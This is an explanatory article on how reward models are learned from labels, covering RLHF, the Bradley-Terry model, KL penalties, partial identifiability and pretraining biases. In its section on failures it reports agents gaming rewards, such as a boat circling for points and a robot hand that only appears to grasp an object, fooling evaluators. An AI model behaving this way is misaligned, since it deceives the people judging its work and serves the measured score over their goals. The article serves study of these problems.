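# Learned reward functions and the limits of their training labels

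## How an agent's reward is learned from labels

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. Most practical tasks, unlike games, have no built-in score, so engineers often train a model to produce one. They collect examples of behaviour, have people or other programs judge them, and fit the model to predict the judgements. The agent then trains with these predictions as its reward. Developers used a version of this procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. The judgements cover only a small part of what an agent could do, but the model also scores everything else. If those scores are wrong, the agent can become very good at something its designers did not want.

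Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation in which the agent acts, such as a current temperature of 65°F. The *actions* are turning the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". More generally, a policy gives each action a probability. The *reward* is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions. It depends on both the policy and how fast the room cools, so changing the policy also changes which states the agent reaches.

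The same terms apply to language models in a simpler form. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the two together are the trajectory. The model usually receives one reward, for the complete answer.

The *true reward* is the score that expresses what the designers want. A *reward model* is trained on labels to predict the true reward, and its predictions then serve as the training signal for a policy. In experiments, researchers often choose a task whose true reward they know, hide it from the learner, and use it to generate labels and grade the result. Outside the laboratory, nobody can write down the true reward, which is why designers use a reward model.

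### Why engineers learn rewards

The thermostat's reward can be written in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the modern method, gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A robot trained on a rough approximation may earn a high reward without scrambling the egg properly.

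OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares two ways of teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. In the first, the robot learned from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour of one evaluator's time. In the second, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula that combined the robot's height, its backward rotation and the motion of its joints. The formula worked, but the flip was less elegant. The evidence is modest because the comparison covers only one trick, and the people who judged its elegance had built the preference-based method. It does show why that method is appealing, since most people can recognize a backflip without being able to define it in terms of joint velocities.

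A person could in principle reward the agent directly, but this would take too much human time because the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. By using a reward model to do the scoring, Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base the approach on two assumptions. The first is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer can be as hard as giving it. The second is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They acknowledge that machine learning often performs poorly outside its training data, which they consider relevant to this assumption but not a contradiction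 of it. Whether they are right depends largely on how much of the agent's later behaviour resembles the training data.

### From behaviour to labels to policy

The process begins with examples of behaviour, and researchers must choose where to get them. Christiano and colleagues cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's own attempts. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to produce trajectories ranging from skilled to very poor. For a language model, engineers typically sample two or more answers to the same prompt.

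Next comes the labelling. A *label* is a judgement that goes into training the reward model, and it can take several forms:

- A score rates one piece of behaviour on a scale, for example from 1 to 5.
- A comparison records which of two pieces of behaviour the evaluator prefers. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning.
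- A demonstration is an example that somebody offers as good behaviour. The fitting procedure, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward that makes the demonstrated trajectories more probable than the alternatives. Somebody must be able to perform the task, which is a problem for robots with many joints and a very non-human shape.
- A program's verdict reports whether an answer passes a mechanical check, such as a set of software tests or a comparison with the known solution to a maths problem.

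Engineers often use a program's verdict directly as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They can also use the verdicts as labels to train an *outcome reward model*, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct.

Language models can also stand in for human evaluators. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), compares these sources of labels and finds a gap between label and intention in each. An AI judge passes its blind spots on to the reward. A program's check is objective but covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn the same mark as a sound derivation.

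Engineers then fit the reward model to the labels and use it to train the policy. In each of many rounds, the agent acts, the reward model scores the result, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Some systems keep collecting labels while the agent learns. Others use a *frozen reward model*, which receives no new labels while a policy trains on it. The datasets can be small by the field's standards. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy.

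### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison reveals which item won, and the agent needs a number. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden reward *r* and that the chance of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

For a trajectory, *r* is the sum of the rewards at each step. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that A is preferred. A difference of 1 in A's favour raises the chance to 73%, a difference of 2 to 88%, and a difference of 5 to more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

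The predicted choice between two options depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 102, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

To fit the model, engineers minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Let *p* be the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers A, and let *y* be 1 if the evaluator did choose A and 0 if the choice was B. The loss for that comparison is

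loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, so the predicted probability *p* that an evaluator chooses A is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the evaluator chooses A and 1.31 if the evaluator chooses B. Widening the gap to 2 lowers the loss for a correct prediction to 0.13 and raises the loss for a wrong one to 2.13. If 100 people compare the same pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.67 at a gap of 2. The best fit is a gap of about 1, where the predicted share equals the observed share. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general result that minimising this loss is equivalent to bringing the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the win rates in the data.

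When every label favors the same option, widening the gap between the two options' predicted rewards always lowers the loss, so training can widen the gap without limit. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

Bradley-Terry simplifies preferences by placing everything on a single scale, although people disagree and care about several things at once. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well. A limit that matters more here is that the loss adds up errors only over the labelled pairs. The reward model still scores behaviour outside those pairs, and the score depends on the labelled examples and how the model happens to generalise from them.

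### The KL penalty

If the policy simply maximised the reward model's score, it could move a long way from the behaviour that the evaluators judged. Engineers usually add a cost for moving, the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily the new policy is penalized for diverging from it. The divergence is the average, over answers the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is than it was under the reference model. An answer that is now ten times as likely contributes log 10, about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 it needs 0.23 extra reward to offset the penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations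 used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each outcome by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 1, if one outcome scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the scores, so this happens whether the extra point reflects real quality or an error in the reward model.

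### Four ways to end up with the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. Someone had written the reward by hand, without using labels, and had left out the goal of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to rewarding steps along the way, because the points for targets changed which policy was best.

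Labels can also be wrong. In one experiment with human comparisons, a robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators were fooled, and the reward model accurately reproduced their mistaken judgements. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

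Correct labels do not guarantee a correct reward. Tien and colleagues trained a simulated robot to feed a person with a spoon. In nearly all the labelled trajectories, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so its distance from the mouth was correlated with its position along the front-to-back line. The learned reward relied on position. It ranked unseen trajectories of the same kind very accurately, but it gave still higher scores to moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, which means learning a reward that accurately predicts labels set aside for testing but produces poor behaviour when a policy maximises it.

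In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of several, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of a robot at work. Robometer could score opening the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle one. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the same policy was trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed. This example isolates the effect of labels less well than the feeding robot does, because Luo and colleagues used an existing reward model and did not control the labels it was trained on. It does show the problem in a current system, and the effect appeared again on a physical robot.

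Finally, a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which only reaching a coin earns a reward. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires this competence, so it excludes agents that merely break down or act at random. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a flawed reward and a misgeneralised goal can also occur together.

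The score given to the bad behaviour helps distinguish these cases. Running past the coin earns nothing, so the reward is sound and the fault lies in the policy. The circling boat, the deceptive hand and the misplaced spoon all score well. The hand and the spoon differ in how a person who saw the behaviour would label it. Anyone would mark down a spoon behind the head, so further labels could in principle repair that reward. More labels of the hand from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the error, because from that angle it appeared to be grasping the object.

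What follows is mainly about reward misidentification and secondarily about wrong labels. The two are hard to separate in practice. Tien and colleagues found that noise in the stated preferences can make misidentification worse.

Learning a reward from labels depends on *coverage*, meaning how much of the behaviour a trained policy will produce appears in the labelled data. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives a household example. Somebody shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. If the demonstrations include no other liquids or electronics, "avoid laptops" explains them just as well as "keep liquids away from things that water would damage".

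*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It can come from a change in the environment, such as when a robot enters an unfamiliar kitchen. In reward learning, the training process also causes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that evaluators judge the answers of one policy, and optimisation then creates another policy with different answers. Styles and loopholes that were rare among the labelled answers can become common, and the reward model then has to extrapolate.

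*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the measured reward but does not serve, or even harms, the true one. The term covers hand-written rewards, like the boat's, as well as learned ones. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter, formal definition, under which hacking occurs only when optimising the imperfect reward lowers the expected true reward. If the true reward is the success rate, the drawer-opening policies would not qualify, since they succeeded more often after training. The broader definition includes them, which is a reason to prefer it, because anyone who watched only the success rate would have missed the growing number of wrong drawers.

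## What a set of labels leaves undecided

Labels constrain only some of a reward model's scores, so many different rewards can fit the same labels equally well. Researchers call a reward *partially identifiable* when the data narrow it down only to a group of candidates. More labels of the same kind may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains that if two rewards lead an expert to behave identically, no number of demonstrations can separate them. Similarly, no number of comparisons can separate two rewards that produce identical preferences.

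Early work on learning rewards from demonstrations had already identified this problem, which Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of watching the expert can rule this reward out.

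Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Someone training a policy needs only a reward that has the same best policy as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask, for each kind of label, whether all the rewards that fit the labels would lead to the same result in the intended use.

### Differences that do not change the best policy

Amin and Singh give an example with four states. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward in the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second. They compare this to counting in dollars or cents.

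Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how many steps it takes. A robot that loses 1 point per step until it leaves a maze has a reason to hurry. If we add 2 to the reward at every step, the robot gains 1 point per step and has a reason to stay. The scale of the rewards also matters when training includes a KL penalty, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β.

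Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes, now called potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then replace the reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′* with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Each step adds to the agent's reward the discounted potential of the state it enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves.

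*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this does not change which policy is best. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving a total of γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The last state's term approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer, and in a trajectory that ends, the final state's potential must be zero. What remains depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

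Engineers use shaping deliberately, for example to reward a robot for getting closer to its target. An agent cannot gain from circling under such a reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, and only the discounted sum is the same for every policy. The points for targets in CoastRunners did not have this form, so an agent could gain from circling there.

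Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only safe addition for someone who knows nothing about the environment. In one known environment, many other changes are safe too. Skalse and colleagues worked out what various labels would leave open even if the supply were unlimited:

| Labels | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Exact scores for whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at the start; anything the agent can never reach |
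| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; anything the agent can never reach |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Only transitions that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and transitions that cannot happen |
| Demonstrations by an expert who sometimes errs in a known way | Shaping; how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes; anything the agent can never reach |
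| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Also how much worse the rejected actions are, and nearly everything about states the expert never visits |

Evaluators who make mistakes can provide more information than evaluators who never do. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same, but suppose an agent can choose between the middle outcome and a coin flip between the other two, which has an average reward of 5. It should take the coin flip in the first case and the middle outcome in the second. If evaluators err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, how often they disagree about a pair reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and on seeing each pair often enough to know the rate of disagreement.

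The overall result is fairly reassuring. For most kinds of label, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if a policy is trained to optimality on the learned reward and then used in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, for the reason just given. But the result assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce labels, and no real project has either.

### When the environment changes

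Shaping remains harmless in a new environment if the reward depends on the state that the agent actually reaches. Problems arise when a reward model receives only the current state and the action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) show in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the shaping term then depends on the state that the action led to during training.

Imagine a robot between two doors. The left door leads to a kitchen, where it can make coffee for a reward of 1, and the right door leads to an empty cupboard. The discount factor is 0.9, and the learned reward happens to include a potential of 10 for the kitchen. Going left earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Making the coffee then earns 1 − 10 = −9, or −8.1 after discounting. The total is 0.9, exactly what coffee one step away is worth under the true reward. Now somebody swaps the rooms:

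| Total reward | Kitchen on the left: go left | Kitchen on the left: go right | Rooms swapped: go left | Rooms swapped: go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Learned reward, bonus tied to the room reached | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Learned reward, bonus tied to the action | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | −8.1 |

Both learned rewards are perfect in the original building. After the swap, the one whose bonus depends on the action sends the robot into the cupboard.

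Fu and colleagues found this failure in simulation when they learned rewards from an expert's demonstrations in one environment and used them to train new policies in another. In a small maze, the expert had to go round a wall on the left, but in the test the open route was on the right. Rewards that could depend on the action favoured the old path, which was now blocked. Only their own method, restricted to rewards that depend on the state alone, consistently led the agent to the goal. In a second test, they disabled and shrank two legs of a four-legged robot. With the restricted reward, the robot learned to crawl forward with a new gait and scored 130, against 316 when trained on the true reward. With the other methods, it did not move forward at all.

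The guarantee for a learned reward that depends only on the state requires the true reward to depend only on the state too. The restriction also lowered performance on a simulated running robot whose environment did not change, where the restricted version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

Demonstrations can also leave undecided how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads to one of two streets with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 2 for the two streets give the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, or −100 and 102, and the expert behaves identically under all of them. If roadworks make the first street certain, the action's reward becomes 0, 1 or −100. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward learned from such data could assign any value to an action wherever the new environment responds to it differently. The proof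 needs rewards that depend on the state reached, so it does not cover the restricted rewards of Fu and colleagues.

Watching the expert in more than one environment removes much of the ambiguity. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021), two environments are typically enough if they respond differently enough to the expert's actions. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a few. These results assume experts who behave exactly as the theory prescribes. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a case with two experts who are only approximately optimal. The reward learned from them performs very poorly in a third environment, even though the first two environments differ in the required way.

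### Pairs that no label connects

A language model that gives one answer to one prompt has no later states, so shaping reduces to adding the same constant to the reward for every answer to that prompt. This is harmless because the model does not choose its prompts. Adding a constant to the rewards for only some of the answers can change which answer ranks highest.

Evaluators might compare four answers to the same prompt in only two pairs, preferring A to B 73% of the time and C to D 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is then 1 point above B's, and C's is 1 point above D's. If B's reward is 0 and A's is 1, D's can be any value *k*, as long as C's is *k* + 1. The average loss is 0.58 for every *k*, so minimizing the loss does not determine *k*.

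The policy, however, depends on *k*. Suppose the reference model gives all four answers the same probability and β is 1. If *k* is 5, the trained policy gives C 73% of the time, D 27%, and A or B less than 1%. If *k* is −5, it gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. Both rewards fit the labels perfectly, and both would fit further labels on the same two pairs equally well. One of the two policies might give terrible answers almost every time.

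Comparing A with C repeatedly would settle the question. If evaluators preferred A 73% of the time, the best fit would be *k* = −1, which would also place B a point above D, although nobody compared those two. A single judgement would not be enough, because the loss would keep falling as the gap between A and C widened.

A graph of the example has a dot for each answer and a line between any two answers that somebody has compared. The labels determine the difference in reward between any two answers in the same connected cluster, but not between answers in different clusters.

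A neural network computes scores from features that many answers share, so if evaluators prefer polite answers to a thousand prompts, the score of a polite answer to another prompt rises too. Without shared features, a reward model trained on one comparison per prompt would have no basis for scoring any other answer. Whether two answers are linked therefore depends on the model as well as the labels.

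### Measuring connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this idea into a measure called *connectivity*. Take any two reward functions *f* and *g* that the chosen type of model could represent. For a pair of answers, *f* predicts one gap in reward and *g* another. Square the difference between these gaps and average it over a set of pairs to get the disagreement between *f* and *g*. In the version for a general test set,

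connectivity = the smallest possible value of (disagreement on the training pairs) / (disagreement on the test pairs)

where the search for the smallest value runs over all choices of *f* and *g*. A value near zero means that two rewards can agree on almost everything in the training data and still disagree widely on the test.

With the four answers above, the rewards for *k* = 5 and *k* = −5 agree on all the training pairs, so connectivity is zero for any test that includes A against C. Suppose each answer has its own freely adjustable score and the test covers all six possible pairs equally. Connectivity rises to about 0.015 if 1% of the training comparisons are between B and C and the rest are split between the original pairs, and to 1 if the training comparisons also cover all six pairs equally.

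The second ingredient is the *margin*, the gap between the true rewards of two answers. A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so pairs with large margins are easier. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two in a guarantee that holds with high probability for any threshold *m*:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least m) − C / (m² × connectivity)

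Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. C grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks as the number of labels grows. The guarantee assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the chosen type of model can represent the true reward.

The first test of the theory used artificial data with 16 items and a known true reward, and varied how the losing item in each comparison was chosen. When the losers were almost always very poor or almost always very good, connectivity was more than a hundred times lower than with nearly even sampling, and accuracy was lower too. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Connectivity describes the worst case over all the rewards a model could represent, and the true reward may be easier to learn. Raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

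The test on real data used four public preference datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The researchers took 10,000 pairs from each dataset and used them to train a linear reward model on top of a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback pairs labelled by a stronger reward model.

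| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but higher accuracy than both safety datasets, which fits the claim that connectivity matters. UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy, with fairly high connectivity and the largest margins. But four datasets is a small sample, and the theory doesn't explain every difference. PKU-SafeRLHF had slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite lower connectivity and a smaller margin.

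The absolute values are also hard to interpret. When training and test pairs come from the same distribution, connectivity should be 1 by definition, but the estimate for UltraFeedback tested on UltraFeedback is about 0.0009, lower than the estimate for SHP. It seems safer to treat these figures as a rough ranking. That could still help someone choose a dataset, because accuracy measured on the dataset's own pairs would give no information about links to other kinds of answer.

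### What fills the gap

Training produces one reward function, even when the labels are consistent with many. For a language reward model, the model it started as is a major influence on which one training produces. Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from a huge body of text and adjust it to predict preferences.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the original model survives in a reward model. It covers ten leading open reward models from RewardBench, a public ranking. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. In an earlier study, two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one based on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest,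 and the one based on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

The study tested whether this was more than a curiosity by using a word list that psychologists had compiled and validated. The list separates words about *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", from words about *communion*, the formation of relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Each reward model ranked the words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

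On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. If a model had simply given high scores to certain words, it would have ranked them highly on both kinds of question. A similar tendency may explain some of the results of a second test, which used words for moral values, because the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction whether the question was about the best thing or the worst.

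The effect sizes for agency and communion were between 0.40 and 0.43, which counts as a medium effect. They were measured as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random draw from the higher group would score higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The two families also overlap at the top of their rankings, where both had more communion words than agency words. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

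The same pattern appeared in the underlying language models before any reward training. Gemma 2 2B gave relatively more probability to communion words, and Llama 3.2 3B to agency words, both before and after instruction tuning.

Those comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the starting model, because the ten reward models also differed in other ways. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing while still clearly present.

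When the runs were repeated with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, more data shrank the gap between Gemma and Llama, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Mitigating the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. That is around three times the 33,000 prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, although prompts and pairs are different units.

Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and their gap to both Gemma and Llama remained at 100,000 pairs, the largest amount of data. A large gap between Gemma and Llama also persisted in two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team used a method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too, so this result is weaker evidence about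 the effect of more data than the number of pairs suggests.

The controlled runs are good evidence that identical labels can produce different rewards, but weaker evidence about why. The preference data may contain little information about whether freedom is better than love, in which case both rewards fit the labels and which one is learned depends on the starting model. But the researchers left the original weights in place and trained only a small set of adjustments, so heavier training on the same pairs might have removed some of the difference. Measuring how well each reward model fits the labels that concern agency and communion would help separate these explanations.

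Single-word tests also do not show how a reward model's leanings affect its scores for long answers. A model scoring a page of advice responds to accuracy, structure and tone as well as values, so a leaning towards "freedom" might change which of two essays scores higher, or might make no practical difference. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit the questions they can ask. They cite earlier searches that found similar patterns in high-scoring answers, but those answers were at most nine tokens (word fragments) long. They also did not train a policy on the rewards. They expect the leanings to carry over to language models trained on these scores, which is plausible because the KL-penalised policy multiplies probabilities by exp(r/β), but this has yet to be tested on answers of the length people read.

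## What labels on expert, random and invented behaviour each teach

An agent moves along a line of positions numbered 0 to 10, and the true reward at each position is minus its distance from the goal at 7. An expert walks from 5 to 7, and an evaluator correctly scores positions 5, 6 and 7 as −2, −1 and 0. The rule "position minus 7" fits all three labels exactly.

| Position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
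|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Position minus 7 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the reward this rule predicts walks past the goal and stops at 10, where the learned reward is 3 and the true reward is −3. More walks by the same expert would not correct the rule, because the expert has no reason to go past 7. A policy that moves at random sometimes goes past 7 and so provides labels that contradict the rule. The label at position 8 is −1, where the rule predicts 1, and the label at position 9 is −2.

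These labels are useful because they come from positions beyond the goal, not because the wandering is clumsy. Positions 0 to 4 are also bad, but the rule happens to be right about them, so no number of labels there would disprove it. Whether a wandering policy reaches the informative positions depends on where it starts. If it steps left or right with equal probability, it reaches position 8 within ten steps about 34% of the time from position 5, but only 7% of the time from position 2.

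### Expert behaviour alone

The expert on the line received scores, but demonstrations usually come with none, so engineers have to infer a reward from the expert's behaviour alone. One approach trains a classifier to give 1 to states from the demonstrations and 0 to states from other recordings, and uses its output as the reward. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* that with few demonstrations, the classifier can achieve a perfect score by memorising the expert's states and giving 0 to everything else. On the line, such a reward would be 1 at positions 5, 6 and 7 and 0 elsewhere. An agent starting at 2 would get no guidance, and an agent at 5 would have no reason to continue to 7.

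Żołna and colleagues tested this extreme case with a simulated robot arm that handles blocks. For each of four tasks, they had 8,000 recorded episodes and used between 161 and 298 of the successful ones as demonstrations. They gave every state in the demonstrations a reward of 1 and every state in the other recordings a reward of 0, then trained a policy on these rewards, which they call flat rewards. The scores below are roughly the number of steps, out of 400, that the arm spent with the task solved.

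| Training signal | Sliding a block | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rewards | 58 | 208 |
| Imitation of the demonstrations, with no reward | 181 | 129 |
| Reward model with general safeguards against memorising | 173 | 232 |
| The same, plus a correction for hidden successes | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The general safeguards were to train the reward model on altered copies of the camera images and to keep half of the other recordings out of its training data. The correction, called positive-unlabelled learning, deals with a different flaw. About a quarter of all the recorded episodes were successful, but most of those were among the "other recordings", so the classifier learned to score them 0. Positive-unlabelled learning treats these recordings as a mixture of successes and failures and adjusts the loss accordingly. Flat rewards have both flaws, so their poor result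 on the sliding task cannot be attributed to memorising alone.

Some difficulties would remain even with unlimited demonstrations. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, consider a learner whose only data are recordings of one expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. Suppose the expert is a driver who pays at a parking meter. Paying loses the driver 1 point, while walking away loses nothing at first but leads to a fine of 50. The recordings never show what happens to a driver who walks away, so the learner cannot rule out that walking away leads to exactly the same future as paying. In that case the expert's choice would make sense only if paying were in itself at least as rewarding as walking away.

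Proposition 8.1 in the paper generalises this. If a reward is guaranteed to make the expert's behaviour optimal, whatever the untried actions lead to, it must score the expert's action at least as high as every alternative in every state the expert visits. The true reward in the parking example fails this condition because paying scores lower at the moment of choice and is worthwhile only because it avoids the fine. A learner that requires this guarantee is therefore limited to rewards that favour the expert's action at every step, which is close to copying the expert. Practical methods do not require the guarantee, so they can choose a reward like the true one, but the demonstrations alone cannot confirm the choice.

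The limit no longer holds if the learner knows what one alternative action leads to and that result differs from the result of the expert's action. By Proposition 8.2, some rewards can then score the alternative higher and still be certain to make the expert optimal. Recordings of a careless driver who sometimes walks away would supply this knowledge. Nobody would need to judge the driver's behaviour, because the recordings are useful for the consequences they show.

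Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, measured how well rewards learned from demonstrations transfer to new situations. In their simplest test, an agent had to reach the centre of a flat surface, and the four demonstrations approached it from four directions. The adversarial method of Fu and colleagues learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. New policies trained on this reward from familiar starting points ended at an average squared distance of 0.08 from the goal. From unfamiliar starting points the average was 0.53, but this estimate is very rough, with a standard error of 0.78 over three runs. The increase was much clearer for f-IRL, another established method, where the distance rose from 0.08 to 1.04 with a standard error of 0.15.

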